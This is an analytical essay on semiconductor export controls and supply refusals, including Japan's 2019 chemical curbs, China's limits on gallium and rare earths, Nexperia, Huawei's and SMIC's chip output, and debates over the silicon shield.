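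CoCom's effect is also hard to measure. An American official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. But a later Pentagon study found that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Lind and Mastanduno blame much of the remaining gap on Soviet central planning, which gave factory managers little reason to adopt new methods. Chinese companies are far better than Soviet factories were at using the technology they obtain.

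The closest parallel to the MATCH Act is the pipeline dispute of 1982. After Poland declared martial law, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts, and the United States withdrew the sanctions within months.

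ChinaTalk thinks the Dutch are less likely to resist as strongly as European governments did in 1982, because those governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens particular companies. The Dutch government would also find it harder to tell ASML to ignore the law, because ASML needs a continuing supply of light sources from San Diego. In 1982 European manufacturers already had some of the American turbine parts they needed, and a French company held a licence to make more.

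## Case histories of refusals by China, Japan and others

In July 2019, while American officials were pressing the Dutch over ASML's EUV machine, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Both countries are American allies, and their dispute had nothing to do with chips. China has since withheld minerals and simple chips, and Taiwan has started to restrict buyers on its own authority.

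### Japan's chemical licences, 2019 to 2023

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each sale of three chemicals to South Korea. Previously, one bulk licence had covered many sales. The rule took effect three days later and applied to hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresists for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used mainly in displays. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred destinations, as EY (2019) reported.

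Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods carelessly, but press reports linked Japan's move to South Korean court rulings in 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. The chip industry was alarmed because three companies, two of them South Korean, made more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to USITC, an American trade agency.

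Japan exported 479 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June (The Japan Times, 2019). In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared these exports with Japan's sales of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. They estimate that Japan's export restriction cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter, and sales were still depressed in 2021. To test whether chance could explain the fall, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if the restriction had applied to some other product or country. The actual fall was well outside the usual range of results.

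Trade data barely show what happened to the restricted EUV photoresists, because they make up less than 1% of their customs category by weight. But the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold, mostly because the average price per kilogram jumped. This suggests that the imports shifted from ordinary resist to the EUV type, which costs around $4,000 a kilogram. Samsung was buying it from a Belgian joint venture based partly on technology from JSR, a Japanese company. Japan's licensing rule did not stop a Japanese company from supplying South Korea through a factory abroad.

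Neither Samsung nor SK hynix reported a halt in chip production. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak that year, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence of an effect inconclusive. They also found that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter, and suggest that South Korean companies paused purchases while their supply of chemicals was uncertain. That is weak evidence too, since memory makers had other reasons to cut investment and a few large deliveries can greatly change a quarter's figures.

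The South Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) over seven years to make such materials at home. A local company, Soulbrain, learned to mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the necessary purity, and by September 2020 Samsung was using domestic supplies for part of its production. South Korea imported more of the other two chemicals from Japan in 2020 than in 2019, according to ETNews. Japan therefore lost business mainly in the chemical it had held back.

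In December 2019 Japan again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresists (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). It kept the other restrictions until March 2023, when a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed compensating the forced-labour victims through a Korean foundation. South Korea then withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan got much of what it wanted, but nearly four years after imposing the restrictions and from a government that had its own reasons for seeking better relations. By then the restrictions probably had little influence on the outcome.

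### Gallium and germanium, 2023 to 2026

China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. The price of gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $380 a year later, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025). Every export needed a named final user, so traders abroad struggled to rebuild their stocks. The price of germanium in Rotterdam was 56% higher after a year, according to Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China's germanium, gallium, graphite export controls*.

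In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Compound Semiconductor's *China suspends US export ban on Ga and Ge and Sb* describes the ban as retaliation. European prices hardly moved that week. Chinese customs had recorded no direct exports of either metal to the United States since licensing began, and a trader told Fastmarkets that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing".

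American buyers found other ways to get gallium but had more trouble getting germanium metal. The table's figures come from Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026) and Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026), both written for the US Geological Survey. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal, kg | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Average value per kg of those imports | $365 | $439 | $580 |
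| US imports of germanium metal, kg | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| US imports of germanium in dioxide, kg | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| European price of germanium metal, per kg | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |

Gallium imports more than doubled in the first full year of a ban on Chinese sales. They exceeded reported consumption of 19,000 kilograms, but users did not report larger stocks, so traders or other buyers may have been hoarding gallium. Total germanium imports fell by only a quarter because imports of germanium dioxide rose. In earlier years, most of the dioxide had come from Belgium and Canada, and Tolcin thinks buyers were hurrying to avoid possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

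*The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a 2026 analysis by Hart and Funaiole for the think tank CSIS, traces much of the gallium to Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. Of these, only Japan has recently produced new gallium in quantity, but all can recover it from chipmaking scrap. That scrap came from Chinese metal, so recycling postpones the shortage but does not end dependence on China. An American company also reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries.

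China suspended the ban in November 2025, but the shortage got worse. Hart and Funaiole report that China's total exports of unworked gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring of 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram that April, while the price inside China stayed steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had permits for most customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States.

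The White House said that general licences under the deal would in effect remove all the controls introduced since 2023. China suspended the 2024 ban but said nothing about ending the 2023 licensing system. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons for the missing licences: China may have a backlog, worry about military use, want to help Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, or want to keep bargaining power. A backlog is a less convincing reason each month, and it does not explain why AXT's American customers fared worse than its other customers.

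Even at the record price, the gallium that the United States imported in 2025 would cost only about $46 million. This supports Akimitsu's argument that losing a cheap input matters more than paying a higher price for it. Before the ban, USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimated that a complete loss of Chinese supplies of both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its output. Some users would suffer far more than the economy as a whole, especially makers of military radar, for which Schnebele says there is no effective substitute for gallium-based chips.

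Companies have announced new gallium plants in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Hart and Funaiole do not expect the US-backed projects to reach full capacity before mid-2027, almost four years after China's first restriction. Yet Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia have idle plants able to make 100 tonnes a year, about five times what the United States uses. Their owners may be keeping them shut because they fear competition from cheaper Chinese metal.

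### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that the rule covered their metals, alloys, compounds and oxides. It also covered magnets containing the elements and, unlike the gallium ban, applied to every country.

Its effects reached factories within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. The price of yttrium oxide in Europe rose from less than $10 a kilogram at the start of the year to more than $100 in November. Toolmakers need yttrium for etching chambers, so the price rise was more relevant to chipmaking than the magnet shortage was, although chip factories kept running.

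The United States responded with its own controls, including the brief ban on chip design software. China then eased some licences in June and July. The next round began on 29 September, when Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China announced its much wider rare-earth rules, which would also have applied to foreign goods, and the next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. The law firm Pillsbury lists six Chinese announcements that the deal suspended.

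| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | October rare-earth rules; ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States |
| Also offered | Lower tariffs | General mineral licences; purchases of soybeans |
| Kept | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | April rare-earth licensing; ban on sales to American military users |

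Many people see the truce as one veto cancelling another, and the timing supports this view. Each government suspended its newest and widest rule within days of the other, and both later extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027.

But the vetoes cancelled only the latest escalation, and both sides kept their older controls. Tariffs and farm purchases were part of the same bargain, so nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to the minerals alone. China may also have gained more than the paired suspensions show. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had secured an easing of the American technology embargo (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

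In early December 2026 the uneasy truce still held. Trump and Xi had met three times that year, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, and Beijing did not mention rare earths in its public account of the meeting. A former Chinese diplomat said that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which leaves it with something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

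Washington did become tougher. Its rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A week later it announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess factory capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report. The day before that announcement, China had extended its suspension of the gallium ban. A Chinese researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension a sign of goodwill, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed that it lasts only two months. Analysts expected the presidents to extend the wider truce at a summit in Miami later in December.

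### Nexperia and the car industry

Nexperia makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, mostly diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each. Its headquarters are in the Netherlands, its main wafer factory is in Hamburg, and about 70% of its chips go to China for packaging. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024.

The Dutch economy minister took control of major decisions at Nexperia on 30 September 2025, fearing that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. The day before, Washington had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, which would have included Nexperia. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive the same week.

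Carmakers began to run short within a month. Honda stopped production in Mexico, cut output in the United States and Canada, and expected the shortage to reduce its annual profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). Volkswagen and other European manufacturers searched for substitutes. Infineon, Onsemi and others sell similar parts, but a carmaker has to test even a two-cent replacement before using it.

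After the Busan meeting, China allowed exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to the company's main Chinese plant, saying the plant had not paid for them, and the Chinese management was looking for wafers in China. In February 2026 the Dutch court ordered an investigation of the company and kept the chief executive out of office.

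The Dutch government had authority over the headquarters but none over the packaging plant in Dongguan, and it seems to have underestimated how much that plant mattered. AI hardware has a similar weakness because the processors TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan could hold them back, much as China held back wafers made in Germany.

The comparison with Nexperia overstates how easily China could stop the supply of AI hardware by the same method. Nexperia's parts are old technology and were hard to replace mostly because approving substitutes takes time. China does not package Nvidia's best accelerators. AI servers contain thousands of simple power components, some of them Chinese, but server makers can pay many times the usual price and can approve new parts faster than carmakers can. The comparison understates the danger of losing Taiwan's packaging, because a customer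 cut off from TSMC's lines would not have several competitors offering nearly the same service.

### Taiwan's own restrictions in 2025

Taiwan added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei almost five years earlier under an American rule, so the listing changed little for advanced processors. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese companies, which now needed their government's permission to sell controlled goods to the listed organisations. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that several of these companies were supplying chemicals and construction work to Chinese chip plants linked to Huawei.

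The listing also gave Taiwan's government its own power to refuse. If Washington relaxed its ban on Huawei in a trade deal, TSMC would still need a Taiwanese licence to supply the company. Taiwan might find it hard to resist American pressure to grant one, though nobody has tested this.

Taiwan used its chips more openly against South Africa that September. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 kinds of chip products there, then suspended the plan two days later after South Africa asked for talks. Carrying out the threat would have cost Taiwan little, because South Africa buys few chips. But South Africa is a major source of platinum-group metals, some of which chipmakers use, and it could have restricted those exports in response.

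### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel in early 2026 disrupted chipmakers' supplies, although no one was targeting chips. About a fifth of the world's oil and a similar share of its trade in liquefied natural gas had been passing through the Strait of Hormuz (Muggah 2026, *How war in the Middle East has exposed the vulnerability*). *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood 2026) reports that the strait's closure hurt consumers around the world as well as Gulf producers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send some oil through pipelines to other coasts, but those pipelines do not carry Qatar's gas.

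Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their fuel. Gas generates almost half of Taiwan's electricity, Qatar had supplied about a third of that gas, and Taiwanese law required importers to hold only about 11 days' worth. Qatar also produces roughly a third of the world's helium. Liquid helium slowly boils off in its shipping containers and starts to escape after about six weeks, so chipmakers cannot stockpile it for long, as toolmakers can with magnets.

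Closing a strait is much less selective than export licensing. A licensing office can refuse American buyers and approve German ones, as AXT's permits show. Closing Hormuz cut supplies to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China at the same time, and Iran had no role in the chip supply chain that it could use to bargain over processors.

Chip production withstood the shock. TSMC reported a record quarterly profit in October 2026, which it could hardly have done if its factories had stood idle for long. Buyers could still get gas and helium from the United States and elsewhere at a higher price. If an enemy blockaded Taiwan itself, these supplies could not get in, and the island's gas would run out long before its factories had used up their stocks of most chemicals.

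## What company data show about the effects of refusal and China's replacements

Case histories cover a few companies, most of them famous. To find out what usually happens after a refusal, economists compare many companies that lost a customer or supplier with similar companies that did not.

### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers 732 Chinese organisations that the US Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or two related lists. It identifies 176 suppliers that were doing business with one of these organisations around the time of its listing. It compares each supplier's results, from three years before the listing to three years after, with those of American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. Tariffs and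 recessions should affect both groups alike, so if a gap opens only after the listing, the listing probably caused it.

The suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after a listing, allowing for movements in the wider market. This comes to about $857 million per supplier, or $130 billion for the 156 suppliers with share-price data. These sums reflect what investors expected, but the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group.

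Part of the damage came from suppliers' caution toward Chinese customers that were not on any list. Suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with these customers and gained 60% to 68% fewer new Chinese customers, possibly because they feared that the goods would be passed on to listed companies. Over the next three years, they did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. TSMC made up for the loss of Huawei because other customers wanted its capacity. A refusal therefore costs a country's companies much less if their product is scarce.

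The listed Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and their number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. But the supplier data don't measure what each supplier provides. A chipmaker that loses Applied Materials and finds a Chinese maker of simpler tools has as many suppliers as before. The share-price data also end in 2022, so they mostly show the effects of listing individual companies and barely cover the country-wide controls of that October.

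### A natural comparison from 2007

An older American rule gives better evidence of how Chinese buyers respond. In 2006 the United States proposed to control 77 categories of goods that might help China's military, but dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

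The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90% in value. Its imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the loss. These companies raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many patents in related technologies as before.

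The comparison is good but not perfect. The two groups differed from the start, because American officials dropped goods that had less military value or that China could easily buy elsewhere. In 2006 Beijing also launched a 15-year science plan with large programmes for chips and machine tools, which may have favoured the controlled technologies. Patents are also a poor measure of success, since many Chinese local governments paid companies to file them.

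### What executives tell investors

Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, studied more recent controls by using language models to process hundreds of thousands of analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. They first used the models to pick out documents that mentioned policies such as tariffs, sanctions or export controls. They then used them to answer roughly 55 questions, including which country imposed the measure, which goods it covered and whether the company changed its prices, investment or research.

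In the version that Maggiori presented in February 2026, the United States imposes 63% of the export-control pressure that companies report, and China receives 64%. Governments apply 45% of the pressure by withholding the chip supply chain's products. This category combines four industry groups, so it also includes computers, industrial machinery, instruments and glass. The percentages are based on how often companies report pressure, so they don't measure how much trade the controls stopped.

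The United States also seems to restrict exports of goods that China would struggle to replace. Clayton and colleagues used a version of their formula for the threatened loss to calculate how much China would lose without each industry's American products. Companies in an industry where that loss ranked near the top were about 2.8 times as likely to report export controls as companies in a typical industry.

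Companies in the country imposing controls mostly report changes in prices, while those in the target country report more investment and research. *Discussion* (Pflueger 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that non-Chinese companies facing export controls were 18 percentage points more likely to say they were raising research spending. For Chinese companies, the difference was 37 points. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori 2026), a later presentation of the project, lists three motives for the extra research in China: to build the blocked technology, to redesign products to work without it, and to win customers who now want a local supplier. Companies with the third motive can gain from controls on their own country.

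Earnings calls leave out Huawei, which has no listed shares and holds none. Executives may avoid criticising their own government, and a Chinese executive has good reason to tell Beijing and investors that the company is developing domestic technology. The language models also make mistakes, and their answers vary more between models than between wordings of the same question. Most importantly, an announcement of more research does not show that the research worked.

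### Huawei's processors

Production figures are a better test. The table uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, to compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, which belongs to the generation before Rubin. A petaflop here means a million billion calculations a second with 4-bit numbers.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
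| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Speed of one chip | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory speed of one chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Computing power of all 2026 output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Its best chip is about half as fast at 8-bit calculations as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by connecting 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This makes Huawei more competitive on large jobs, but each job takes more chips and electricity than on Nvidia's hardware.

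Sales figures make China's position look stronger because they count slow and fast chips equally. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* takes its 41% figure, which is for 2025, from the research firm IDC. It puts Huawei's shipments at 812,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world market. Their share of the computing power is much smaller.

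Many of these chips also have foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock of these parts in 2026, so production in 2027 should show more clearly what China can make alone.

Huawei is trying to release its chips sooner. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Ma (2026), in the Chinese state media report *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, says one version will be ready in the first quarter, nine months ahead of schedule. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and Epoch AI expects the gap in speed between the two companies' best chips to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Peddie (2026), in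 *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has also admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

### SMIC's factories

SMIC makes most of Huawei's new processors with DUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

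The number of wafers is a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 forecast, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors a month. But Huawei's phones and other Chinese chip designers need the same production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon, one of those designers, could reach its goal only if SMIC gave it a larger share of its capacity.

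SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's designs suggest they are low. The 910C had two processor chips of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. In the simple yield model, with 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger chips would work and 45% of the smaller ones. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a company with a less reliable factory would accept a smaller chip.

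SMIC is also slow. It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei is therefore building its own factories. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* says they could match or exceed SMIC's capacity. All these factories still need foreign machines and foreign spare parts for them.

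### CXMT's memory

HBM limits Huawei's output more than processors do in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators divides up as follows:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, probably from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.
- 510,000 use foreign HBM.
- 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC.

Only about one in six chips, or 240,000, therefore has Chinese HBM. At 96 gigabytes each, these chips contain as much memory as 80,000 Rubin accelerators, or about 1,100 of Nvidia's racks. China's HBM is also about two generations behind the best. Neither company publishes its yields, and CXMT's factories rely on imported tools.

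Huawei has designed its chips around this shortage. One version of the 950 uses the slower memory and handles the first step of answering a request, when an AI model processes the user's text. That step needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the version that writes the answer, because that chip has to read the whole model repeatedly.

The shortage should ease before the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia is also getting more computing power from each gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The controls on HBM are thus among the most effective American refusals.

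### Tools, design software and a Chinese EUV machine

Naura, the largest of the Chinese toolmakers gaining ground in etching and deposition, increased its sales by about 35% in 2024, to nearly 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. Such a rule gives toolmakers the customers they need to improve, but it also means sales figures overstate how good the tools are. Chinese tools still contain foreign parts, and no chipmaker has published yields for an advanced line that uses mainly Chinese tools.

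Lithography machines are much harder to replace. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV machine made mostly from domestic parts. SMIC still has to find out whether the machine can run reliably for months, and China would need many more like it to replace the hundreds its factories have bought from ASML.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine with parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects nothing useful until after 2030. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* argues that people who expect restrictions to freeze a technology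 gap have often been too optimistic. The later dates seem more likely, given how long ASML took to develop its own EUV machines.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens still had more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip design software in 2025. Software from Empyrean, the leading Chinese company, can handle the whole design of many analog chips but only parts of the design of advanced processors. SMIC could help Chinese software companies by giving them early data on its manufacturing processes, as TSMC does for the American ones.

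### China's share of AI computing

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | Just over 5% | Leading AI chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, imports | About 10% | Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips |
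| Tao | About 15% | An older Epoch AI estimate, quoted in November 2025 |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which adds that the share has fallen over time. The second, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, relies on customs records and gives the United States 72%. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) also quotes a Chinese figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025. On paper, that equals about 800,000 H100s, or about two weeks of Nvidia's production at its 2026 rate. Illicit trade adds an uncertain amount to China's total.

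All these estimates depend on converting chips into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the usual method divides a chip's top speed by the H100's and ignores memory and software. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less useful work than their rated speed suggests.

Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that leading Chinese AI companies have used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips through the cloud. Where those chips are abroad, they are counted in another country's total. Chinese AI labs therefore have access to more computing power than China's share suggests, but much of it now depends on American licences.

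### What Chinese labs say about the limits

In November 2026 The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the new American rule may not cut off all access.

Other labs have made similar complaints in public. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek said in a late 2025 technical report that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it had been trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far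 more computing power to research.

Chinese companies are under political pressure to praise domestic technology, which makes their admissions that they need foreign chips more credible. Their statements also agree with the production figures. Still, a lab may blame chips for a model that is weak for other reasons.

### Did refusal buy time or speed up replacement?

Supporters say the controls gave American companies time to move ahead by keeping China short of computing power. Testing this requires an estimate of how much computing power China would have if Nvidia had been free to sell there. Chinese customers used to account for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that had continued, China's share of the world's computing power might now be two to five times as large as the newer estimates of 5% to 10%. The true effect is probably smaller, because American cloud companies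 have increased their spending so quickly that China's share would have fallen anyway.

Critics argue that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency. Testing that claim would require knowing how good Chinese suppliers would have become if their customers could still buy the best foreign products. China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable refusal, so state support might have been enough for chips too. But the controls gave local toolmakers customers that subsidies alone had not brought them.

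Martín, an analyst at Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, compares the controls to Napoleon's blockade, which helped build the industries it was meant to starve. Martín's evidence is a chart of Chinese subsidies and restrictions on China from 2017 to May 2026, in which new subsidies follow each tightening. But the chart shows running totals, which can only rise, so the two lines would look related even if neither influenced the other. A better test would compare restricted tools with similar unrestricted ones, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 rule. That would be difficult now, because China directs its subsidies to the same technologies that the United States restricts.

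Both sides can be right, since a country can do more research and still have fewer chips for years. Chinese research spending rose sharply after the 2007 rule, yet 15 years later the United States still had plenty of chip technology to withhold. For AI computing, there is better evidence that refusal delayed China, at least until about 2028, than that it sped up replacement. The reverse is true for etching tools, deposition tools and memory. A government that expects the decisive years of AI development to come before 2030 should therefore value the controls more than one that expects a contest lasting decades.

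China's own choices now cause part of its chip shortage. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI development for some years so that Chinese chipmakers keep their customers. If so, selling China more Nvidia chips would slow its development of replacements less than American supporters of such sales hope.

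## Arguments that mutual dependence restrains or provokes great powers

China is giving up some computing power to reduce its dependence on the United States, and the United States is paying for factories to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. Scholars disagree about whether this makes war more or less likely. Liberal scholars of international relations hold that countries that need each other have more to lose by fighting, while realists hold that a country that needs a rival's goods is in danger and may fight to escape it.

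### War costs more when it ends trade

CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, by Luck and Meissner, traces the liberal argument to Montesquieu and Kant in the eighteenth century and to Norman Angell, who wrote on the eve of the First World War. It runs as follows:

1. War between two countries ends most of the trade between them.
2. The more they gain from that trade, the more they lose by fighting.
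3. Governments weigh this loss against what they hope to win.
4. Other things being equal, countries that trade more are therefore less likely to fight.

The opportunity cost of war is the consumption a country gives up by fighting. Critics point out that Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although the EU was its biggest customer. Liberals can reply that trade only raises the opportunity cost, and some governments will fight anyway. How much a country loses also depends on which goods it trades. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, note that Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption. A country that loses its only source of a necessary machine cannot adjust so easily, so total trade between China and the West is a poor guide to what China would lose.

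### What a conqueror can take

War also becomes less attractive if conquest brings little wealth. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in 1996 that ruthless occupiers can still profit from industrial countries, as Nazi Germany did in Western Europe. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, replies that the countries Liberman studied had fallen to an invader and were probably the ones least inclined to resist occupation.

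Brooks mainly argues that companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader who once would have captured a whole car industry might now get only a transmission factory, and would have to build or buy everything else. Investors would also hesitate to fund new technology under an occupier who could confiscate it. The occupier would struggle to supervise engineers, because it is hard to tell whether someone who seems to be thinking is actually working.

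An invader might capture a stage of production so important that it could charge the rest of the world for access. Brooks answers that buyers would soon switch to other suppliers, for fear of sanctions or a counterattack. His argument works for transmissions, which many companies make, but not for TSMC, whose customers need years to switch. If a captured TSMC could keep running, it would be the kind of prize that Brooks thinks has become rare.

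### The silicon shield

The writer Craig Addison popularized the idea that chips protect Taiwan, in an article in 2000 and a book in 2001. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) describes this "silicon shield" as the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips as it had defended Kuwait for its oil. China later came to depend on Taiwan's chips too, and the argument now includes a second claim, that China will not attack because it would lose access to them.

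David Sacks objects to the first part in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He argues that China wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. McKinney replies that this explains why China might invade but not why it has held back for 75 years. In McKinney's account, the drawbacks of invading have always outweighed the benefits, and chips are now part of that calculation.

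McKinney is right that costs still matter even when the motive is strong. But some of McKinney's own evidence suggests that chips could attract an invasion. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called for China to seize TSMC to secure China's industry.

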